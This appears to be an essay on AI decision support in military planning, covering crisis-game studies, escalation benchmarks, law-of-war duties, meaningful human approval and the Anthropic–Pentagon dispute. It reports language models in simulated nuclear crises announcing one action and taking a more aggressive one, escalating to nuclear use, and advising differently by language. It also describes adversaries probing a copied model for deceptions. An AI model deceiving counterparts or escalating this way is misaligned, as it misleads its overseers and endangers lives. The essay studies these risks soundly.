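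In a simple example, an attacker can strike in the north or the south, and the defender has one reserve. An attack that meets the reserve gains nothing. An unopposed attack gains 10 points in the north or 5 in the south. The attacker has gone north seven times out of ten, so a model trained on that record always sends the reserve north. Once the attacker realises this, it attacks only in the south and gains 5 points each time.

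The defender can do better by being unpredictable. Let q be the probability of sending the reserve north. On average, the attacker gains 10(1 − q) by going north and 5q by going south. The defender's safest choice makes the two equal:

10(1 − q) = 5q, so q = 2/3

The attacker then averages about 3.3 points whichever way the attacks go. A program can solve this instantly, and it can also randomise, which people do badly. Deception defeats software that only extrapolates from past data, but it may not defeat software that reasons about what the opponent expects. Even that software can't predict where tonight's attack will come.

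In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, language models reasoned about their opponents but could still be surprised by them. Each turn, a model forecast its opponent's next action, publicly announced its own, and then chose an action that could differ from the one it had announced. In games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts were off by an average of 85 points on a scale up to 1,000. But the models' forecasts could be badly wrong when a deadline approached and an opponent broke its pattern.

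One of those failures happened in a game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns, often announcing stronger action than it took. On turn 19 it chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, and the simulation's rule for random accidents then turned this into all-out war. Gemini had forecast a conventional attack. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might conceal a real strike, yet it forecast only a threat. A staff officer who read only the forecast would have missed the warning in Gemini's reasoning.

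The models could also deceive. Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but at middle levels it went further than announced in 70 percent of cases. Its opponents did not adjust, even though their records showed the pattern. Planners might therefore find a model useful for designing a deception even if they don't trust it to detect one.

Human staffs fall for deception too. In 1944 the Allies persuaded German commanders that the main invasion of France would come at Calais, and the Germans kept forces there even after the landings in Normandy. Software poses a special danger because many headquarters may use the same model. An enemy who obtains a copy could try thousands of tricks on it in private, and one that worked could fool all the headquarters at once. The enemy may save that trick for a particular battle and win it before the developer discovers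 the trick and retrains the model.

### Friction and the commander's eye

Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general whose *On War* appeared in 1832, used the word friction for the accidents and delays that make simple things difficult in war. For example, a messenger gets lost, rain softens a road, and a battalion arrives three hours late. He thought great commanders coped partly through *coup d'œil*, the ability to see quickly what matters in a confused situation.

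Goldfarb and Lindsay begin their essay with Clausewitz's remark that "talent and genius operate outside the rules". His modern followers argue that rules describe regular cases, but war keeps producing irregular ones, and handling these takes a talent that nobody can write down as rules. A machine that follows rules, they conclude, will therefore fail when a commander most needs it.

This was a good objection to programs such as CADET, whose developers entered tactical knowledge by hand. It is weaker against a language model, because nobody writes the model's rules for interpreting a situation, and the model may learn skills that people can't put into words.

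Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) offer a reason to think that some such skills are hard to learn from examples. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, they list brain functions that shape behaviour but are difficult to infer from it, including flexibility, awareness of one's own thinking, and reasoning from clues to an explanation. They argue that current AI benchmarks hardly measure these functions and that the large neuroscience datasets that might teach them do not exist. The paper's abstract does not mention war, but the commander's eye would seem to draw on several of these functions. Training a model on generals' orders would give it examples of what they decided, but little information about how they recognised the moment to decide. This is still a hypothesis, and models may have abilities that nobody has measured.

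Payne's games included a mild form of friction. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only the affected side knew that this was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. The models took them into account and sometimes tried to exploit them, for example by using an unintended escalation as cover for a deliberate one. They had more trouble with another of Clausewitz's ideas, the culminating point, after which an attacker loses by continuing to advance. They usually kept advancing, although Claude occasionally stopped to consolidate. A random escalation is a much simpler problem than a real battle, where a commander may not know that anything has gone wrong.

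### McNamara's numbers

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, had been president of Ford and relied heavily on statistics. The war in Vietnam had no front line whose movement would show who was winning, so American commanders counted enemy dead. The usual lesson for AI has four steps:

1. An optimising program needs a number to maximise.
2. Much of what matters in war has no natural number.
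3. Planners therefore choose something they can count.
4. People begin to act on the count, and it stops measuring what it once stood for.

The body counts that Gallitelli describes were inflated, but even accurate counts would have measured something that the enemy largely controlled. American strategy aimed to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them, but Pentagon analysts concluded in 1967 that the enemy started most of the fighting. It could therefore limit its losses by fighting less often.

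People chose this measure without AI's help, so Vietnam is mainly a warning about bad measures. Software can make a bad measure more harmful by pursuing it faster and more literally, as Corbett's simulated soldiers did when they collected points without carrying out their mission. A language model does not need a single score to draft a plan, and staff could sensibly ask it how the enemy or their own units might manipulate a proposed measure. The commander would still have to decide what success means.

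### Language models in crisis games

Crisis games test the kind of judgement Goldfarb and Lindsay have in mind, because a player has to weigh territory, reputation and lives. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most models escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

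The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and that changes in the scenario affected them significantly (quoted in Touchent, 2026, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*). The models in both 2024 studies are now several generations old.

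The newer models in Payne's games also escalated readily. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, and the accident rule caused it twice. The other side de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used a very different design. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. By changing which country the model advised and adding sentences about the threat, the team turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, choosing from a fixed list of options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 percent of answers and to threaten nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

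GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, with very different results:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a state through a long crisis that one side must win | In 64% of its games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Answer one multiple-choice question about what a state should do | In under 2% of answers |
| Touchent | Choose the last move of a board game against an opponent that can't retaliate | In 93–100% of runs |

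The percentages count different things, but that can't explain a gap this large. Touchent's prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and launching was always the safest way to win. Payne's games also had a winner and a loser, but the multiple-choice scenarios did not. Calling GPT-5.2 hawkish or restrained therefore means little without specifying the task.

Repeating the same question could also change the answer. In Jensen and colleagues' study, all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Even a model that gave its usual answer 85 percent of the time would give five identical answers only about 44 percent of the time, so the result is less bad than it sounds. It is more troubling that a model's answers to 24 percent of the prompts included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising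 North Korea (31 percent of the time) than when advising the United States (10 percent), though some of that difference may be reasonable because states have different nuclear doctrines.

Advice that changes with the language used is harder to defend. Touchent gave nine models the same scenarios in four languages, with 30 runs for each combination. When Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning and had no need to strike, it launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. A further test kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to write out its analysis in English, up from 40 percent without that instruction, and in 37 percent when told to use Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language.

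These studies show that models can give different advice about escalation for reasons unrelated to the crisis. They don't show that a model would start a nuclear war, and nobody proposes to let one decide. Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison, so officers might be inconsistent too. A staff can easily test a model's consistency by asking the question several times, in different words and perhaps in an ally's language. If the answers disagree, it should not treat any of them as the model's settled answer. Agreement doesn't prove that the advice is good, since Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

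### Human forecasters and faster machines

One objection to these arguments is that human staffs also predict poorly and that machines are improving quickly, and both claims are largely true. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, Friedman found that their intuitions were "overwhelmingly overconfident". If an army leaves forecasts to its officers because machines are unreliable, the officers' forecasts may be no more reliable, and their errors may go unrecorded.

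Keeping such records is difficult because a single result proves little. Friedman points out that a general who estimates a 70 percent chance of winning a battle and then loses may have judged badly or been unlucky. Few commanders fight as many as 20 battles, and even over that many, a general whose 70 percent forecasts were exactly right could easily win as few as 10 or as many as 18.

They do make many smaller predictions, such as whether a bridge will be intact or a unit will arrive by noon. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue in *Strategy Is Only Partly an Illusion* that researchers can objectively assess a critical part of foreign-policy skill, using a standard they call relative foresight. A headquarters could apply this idea by having officers and a model write down probabilities for the same events before an operation, then comparing their scores over a year. This would test who predicts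 well much better than DASH-3, which assessed whether options were workable.

The evidence that AI is improving is strongest for tasks with checkable answers. METR, which evaluates AI, measures a task's length by how long people take to finish it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the work in November with much longer tasks and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Any claim that a planning task is too long or complicated for a machine is therefore likely to be wrong soon.

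Success at long coding tasks is still a poor guide to success at planning. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do substantially worse when evaluators assess their work as a whole than when an automatic test scores it. METR's November update also included tasks that called for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses arise partly because developers train the models with reinforcement learning, which works well when a computer can check the answer and less well when success is hard to define or slow to appear.

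If this gap persists, a planning staff can expect AI to improve quickly at planning schedules, routes and fuel, and more slowly at choosing the main effort or reading an enemy's intentions. Developers could use simulators to score some open-ended planning, but only against a simulated enemy. Armed forces may also be slow to use the abilities models already have. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the pace at which AI transforms society to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities.

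Better models will probably shrink the middle group in the table below, but they will help less with the last group, where people face the same limits.

| Ability in late 2026 | Planning function | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Done well now | Routes, schedules, fuel and loads | Physical limits and records let a staff check the answer |
| Done well now | Matching weapons to a confirmed target | The choices are few, though missing weather or stock data still causes errors |
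| Done well now | Turning a commander's spoken plan into a draft order | The officers who gave the guidance can correct the draft |
| Improving | Proposing courses of action for a small, defined task | Experts can judge whether an option would work |
| Improving | Finding weaknesses in a plan | A staff can examine each objection but can't count those the model missed |
| Improving | Estimating where unseen enemy units are | Terrain and doctrine narrow the possibilities, while decoys widen them again |
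| Improving | Noticing that a plan's assumptions no longer hold | This takes flexibility, which benchmarks hardly measure |
| Limited by the problem | Forecasting uprisings and other rare events | History offers too few similar cases |
| Limited by the problem | Predicting the next move of an enemy who anticipates the forecast | The enemy gains by doing something else |
| Limited by the problem | Showing that the chosen campaign plan was the best one | Nobody sees how the rejected plans would have gone |
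| Limited by the problem | Weighing speed, casualties and the risk of escalation | No measurement can settle what each is worth |

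## Which decisions must stay with people even if a machine could make them?

If a planning system could forecast, see through deception and judge the risk of escalation better than any general, armies could no longer justify keeping decisions with people by arguing that machines decide badly. Three other reasons might still apply: the law places duties on people, somebody must answer for the deaths, and only accountable leaders may decide what a war is for. These reasons are strongest for a few large decisions, such as whether to fight and how much harm to civilians is acceptable. They are much weaker as reasons for requiring a person to confirm every vehicle on a map.

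### Legal duties

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, puts three main duties on an attacker:

- Distinction. Attack only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian buildings as such.
- Proportionality. Do not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions. Do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target turns out not to be military.

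The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions assigns the main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The United States has not ratified the protocol, but according to the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, the rules on attacks bind people, not weapons. A program can't owe a duty or be tried in court. If a headquarters let software plan and order an attack alone, those duties would still apply, but nobody would be carrying them out.

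However, a person who owes a duty can have someone else do the work. Commanders already rely on analysts they have never met and on software that estimates blast damage. If a machine verified targets better than any analyst, the duty to do everything feasible to verify them might require a commander to use it. This objection seems right about verification.

The case for letting a machine decide is weaker for proportionality, which weighs expected civilian harm against anticipated military advantage, because the two have no common unit. Dorsey (2025), in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?*, argues that over-reliance on computational models may displace the contextual judgement that a lawful decision needs, and may make civilian harm seem normal. Armed forces have used a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the expected number of civilian deaths above which a strike needs a more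 senior commander's approval.

Suppose the cut-off is ten expected civilian deaths. Software that checked only this number would allow a strike on a junior supply clerk that would probably kill nine civilians. It would refer a strike on a rocket battery that is shelling a city to a general if 11 deaths were expected, although the first strike is much more likely to be unlawful. A better program could also estimate the military advantage, but somebody would still have to decide how many civilian deaths that advantage could justify.

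The legal argument also holds only while the current rules remain in force. States wrote those rules when only people could plan an attack, and states could change them. Whether they should depends on the other two arguments.

### Someone to answer for the deaths

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of the responsibility argument in *Killer Robots* (2007), which concerns weapons that choose their own targets:

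1. People can fight a war justly only if they can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. If a machine chooses a target in a way that nobody could predict, it is unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned of this, or the commander, who did not control the choice.
3. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because nobody can punish it.
4. Nobody is then responsible, so using the weapon is wrong.

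The responsibility gap that worried Sparrow can also arise with planning software, even though an officer approves what it recommends. The officer may make every required check and still approve a wrong recommendation because the cause of the error is hidden in the model. In that case the officer has done nothing wrong, and the developer may have disclosed the error rate.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller's *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) compares autonomous weapons with other engineered products. It argues that whoever sets the acceptable failure rate is responsible for failures within it, and that the maker is responsible if the product does worse. A year earlier, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens had suggested that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance. That would give a bereaved family someone to hold responsible, but agreeing to take the blame does not put a person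 at fault.

Kahn expects armed forces to settle who is responsible with rules, as they already do when a ship runs aground or a plane crashes. A captain may have to answer for a grounding that happened while he or she was asleep. This is fair because the captain trained the watch and could have changed its orders. An officer who can't inspect, restrict or switch off a planning system lacks that control, so holding the officer responsible would only provide someone to punish.

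Sparrow's argument therefore supports naming a person who has real power over how a force uses the system, but it does not show that this person must make each decision.

### Who may decide what a war is for

According to the argument from authority, the people who will bear the losses, or leaders who answer to them, must decide how many soldiers their country is willing to lose to hold a town, even if they decide badly. The answer is not a fact that a better forecaster could discover. Similarly, a doctor who knows better than the patient which operation would work still needs the patient's consent.

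One objection is that many leaders answer to nobody, and that elected ones often hide what they have done. Nine months after the school strike in Minab, the Pentagon had still not released its report. A machine that had studied what citizens want might also represent them better than a defence minister does.

A minister could use a machine for advice and still lose office for following it. If the machine had the final say, voters could not remove it. They might be able to elect a parliament that could switch it off, but then the parliament would hold the final authority. Leaders can therefore delegate a great deal, as long as someone accountable can take back the decision in time. Nobody can take back a nuclear launch, so it is the clearest case for keeping the decision with a person. This argument does little to defend a dictator's personal control of a war, because the dictator was never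 accountable for it.

### If machines made fewer mistakes

Suppose officers choosing strikes hit the wrong target ten times in 100, and a machine choosing alone does so four times. Requiring a human to choose would then lead to six more wrong strikes in every 100, harming the people in those six buildings.

Nobody has published evidence of such a difference in war. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* contrasts the promise that AI will improve compliance with the law with reports from Gaza, which suggest that decision support can make unlawful harm worse in some circumstances. But a limit meant for very capable machines can't be justified by the failings of current ones, so the objection needs an answer even if the figures are invented.

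Some tasks should be left to the machine. F/A-18 pilots, for example, leave the catapult launch to the flight computer but remain responsible for the aircraft. If good evidence from the same conditions showed that software identified targets better than analysts, it would be hard to defend requiring analysts to identify them instead.

A person and a machine can also share a decision. Suppose the machine nominates 100 targets, four of them wrong, and an officer can veto targets but not add any. If the officer vetoes two of the wrong targets and, by mistake, ten of the 96 sound ones, the number of wrong strikes falls by half, but ten useful attacks are lost. Such a veto can't add a wrong strike, though it would be much more dangerous in missile defence, where refusing to fire can itself kill people.

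A lower error rate also does not determine how many strikes to make. A faster headquarters may strike so much more often that it makes more mistakes in total. Somebody has to decide whether the extra strikes are worth making, and that depends on what the war is for.

### Approval in form only

All three arguments depend on the person who is supposed to decide actually deciding. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that decision support is harmless because it only assists. They describe how armed forces apply the duty of precaution through the targeting cycle, then examine the Israeli army's reported use of such systems since October 2023. Armed forces identify, select and nominate targets before a commander approves any of them. Dorsey and Bo argue that decision-support systems are increasingly involved in these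 earlier steps, and that this can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions.

Suppose a commander receives three plans for taking a town at 5:00 and must choose one by 5:10.

- Options. All three plans attack tonight. Waiting is not among them, because a planner asked the software for ways to attack.
- Time. Ten minutes is enough to read the summaries, but not to reach the officer who knows the district.
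- Information. Each plan shows a figure for expected civilian deaths. The figures assume that most families have left, and this assumption sits in a setting that the commander never sees.

Suppose a commander freely chooses one attack plan over another. That choice decides little more than which road the tanks will take. A planner, a programmer and whoever set the deadline had already decided that the attack would happen that night and that the town would be treated as mostly empty, probably without thinking of these as decisions.

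Human staffs can also steer a commander by presenting a favourite plan beside two poor ones. The commander can question the officer responsible, but a hidden assumption in software may reach every headquarters that uses the system. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* uses the term "distributed agency" for decisions spread over people and machines in this way, often across several connected systems, and doubts that there is a simple fix.

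Dorsey and Bo's case study depends on reports that the Israeli army disputes. An article in *JUSTICE*, a magazine published by an association of Jewish lawyers, defends the army's practice. In its account, the systems only gather intelligence early in a target's "life cycle", and later stages include corroboration and a review by legal advisers, who check the facts as well as the law. This would be a good answer if the advisers had separate evidence and enough time to use it. If they saw only what the system had collected, they could check whether the file was consistent but would have no way to tell whether it was true.

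### What would make approval real

*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson, describes an approver who sees only the final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide. Hudson does not count this as independent judgement. Real approval would need roughly the opposite conditions:

- The approver can refuse without penalty, and waiting or not attacking is always an option.
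- The approver can see the source and age of the main facts and the assumptions behind any estimate, and someone has confirmed the most important fact outside the system.
- The headquarters sets a minimum review time first, and that time limits how many approvals it gives in a day.
- One named person answers for the decision, and the headquarters records what that person saw.

Meeting these conditions would take few officers. At 20 minutes per target, one officer can review 36 targets in a 12-hour shift, so ten officers could cover the roughly 340 strikes a day that the United States reported in Iran. A headquarters that said it could not spare ten officers would be choosing to give other work priority. The conditions would suit planned strikes best, because a crew facing an incoming missile does not have 20 minutes for a review. For the automatic weapons that such a crew operates, the real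 approval has to come earlier, when a commander decides where and when to switch on the automatic mode.

Planted errors, as in an audit, would show whether an officer who has accepted 500 recommendations in a row is still reading them.

Hudson also wants Congress to create a stop rule. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would have to suspend the system in comparable missions, and there would be an independent review and a public account of the system's part in the harm. The rule is based on the "error budget" in software engineering, under which a team stops releasing new features once failures pass an agreed level. An enemy could try to trigger the rule with staged evidence, and a headquarters that lost the system might fall back on older methods that do more harm. Limiting the suspension to comparable missions would reduce both problems but not remove them.

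### National and international rules

Most government rules on military AI address weapons that fire without further human action. Software that recommends a plan usually falls outside these rules because a person still approves the plan.

| Rule | What it asks for | Gap for planning software |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023 | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force | Governs autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, not decision support as such |
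| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Testing, senior oversight of high-consequence uses, and training against automation bias | Covers decision support, but is not binding and has no inspectors |
| UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons | Elements of a possible agreement, with a report due at a review conference in November 2026 | Concern weapons, and need consensus |
| Position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, from 2021 | A ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest | A recommendation to states; its separate advice on decision support is not binding either |
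| US-China statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Does not mention the warnings and advice that lead to the decision |

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not require a person to approve each shot. Kahn defends this flexibility because the right level differs between a catapult launch and an attack on a city, and because people remain responsible in either case. But an officer can't tell from the phrase alone whether a 20-second review is enough.

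A House Armed Services Committee bill for the 2027 budget year would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to systems that support or materially influence operational planning and target development, as well as those that recommend weapons or attacks. Hudson welcomes this but points out that it would not stop the use of a system after a disaster. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy set up a board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, so the board seems able to waive its requirements if they slow delivery.

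More than 50 states had endorsed the Political Declaration by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. Nadibaidze and colleagues complain that the attention to autonomous weapons at the UN has overshadowed other uses of AI that may have more influence on decisions about force. Even a treaty that met every demand made in the weapons talks could leave a system such as Maven largely unaffected. In December 2024, the General Assembly opened a broader discussion of military AI, which began by collecting views. In its submission, the Red Cross recommended reviews after each operation, and retesting or suspending a system when doubts arise about its reliability, safety or legality.

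States that have joined the 1977 protocol must also check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break the law. Müller and colleagues say this duty arguably covers AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war. They doubt that reviewers could reach a firm conclusion, because nobody can fully predict what such a system will do.

The nuclear statement has the narrowest scope and is probably the easiest to agree with. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made it in Peru two months before Biden left office, and it contains no means of verification. A leader could satisfy the statement by keeping full control of the launch order, yet still depend on software for the warning, the list of options and the estimate of how many minutes remain, which would shape much of the decision.

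### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The main facts appear in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always excluded both uses. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

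Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He called current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons but allowed that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. This objection is largely about reliability, so better models could weaken it. His objection to mass surveillance is different, because he thinks that more powerful AI makes surveillance more dangerous and that the law has not caught up.

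The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or, as DW reported, in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He called the demand "a simple, common-sense request" that would keep Anthropic from jeopardising critical operations (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Hegseth told the company that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* gives the fullest version of this argument, which is that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public, and that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

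Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. A little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The same day, Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a firm from defence contracts because of dangers such as spying or sabotage. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon based the designation on two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them.

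On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down Trump's ban, the order to contractors and one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and that Anthropic had no secret access to it once it was deployed. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

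On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. The government had cited a 2025 case in which Claude refused some requests from the federal public-health agency. Lin gave this little weight because the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

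On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The second designation therefore still stood in late November, and the Pentagon had already begun replacing Claude.

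The argument from authority supports the Pentagon's claim that a company should not direct a war, a claim Anthropic did not dispute. It does not settle whether a company may refuse to sell its product for certain uses, or whether a government may punish it for refusing.

Neither side proposed any limit on planning. Amodei's statement lists operational planning among Claude's existing uses in the department, so under either side's terms a staff could have used Claude to rank targets or draft an attack, as long as a person approved the result. The two limits were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not see directly how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the terms through the software, and the Pentagon could move the work to other suppliers. The government itself would have to set any limit that still applied after a change of vendor, and Congress would probably have to set one that still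 applied under a new defence secretary.
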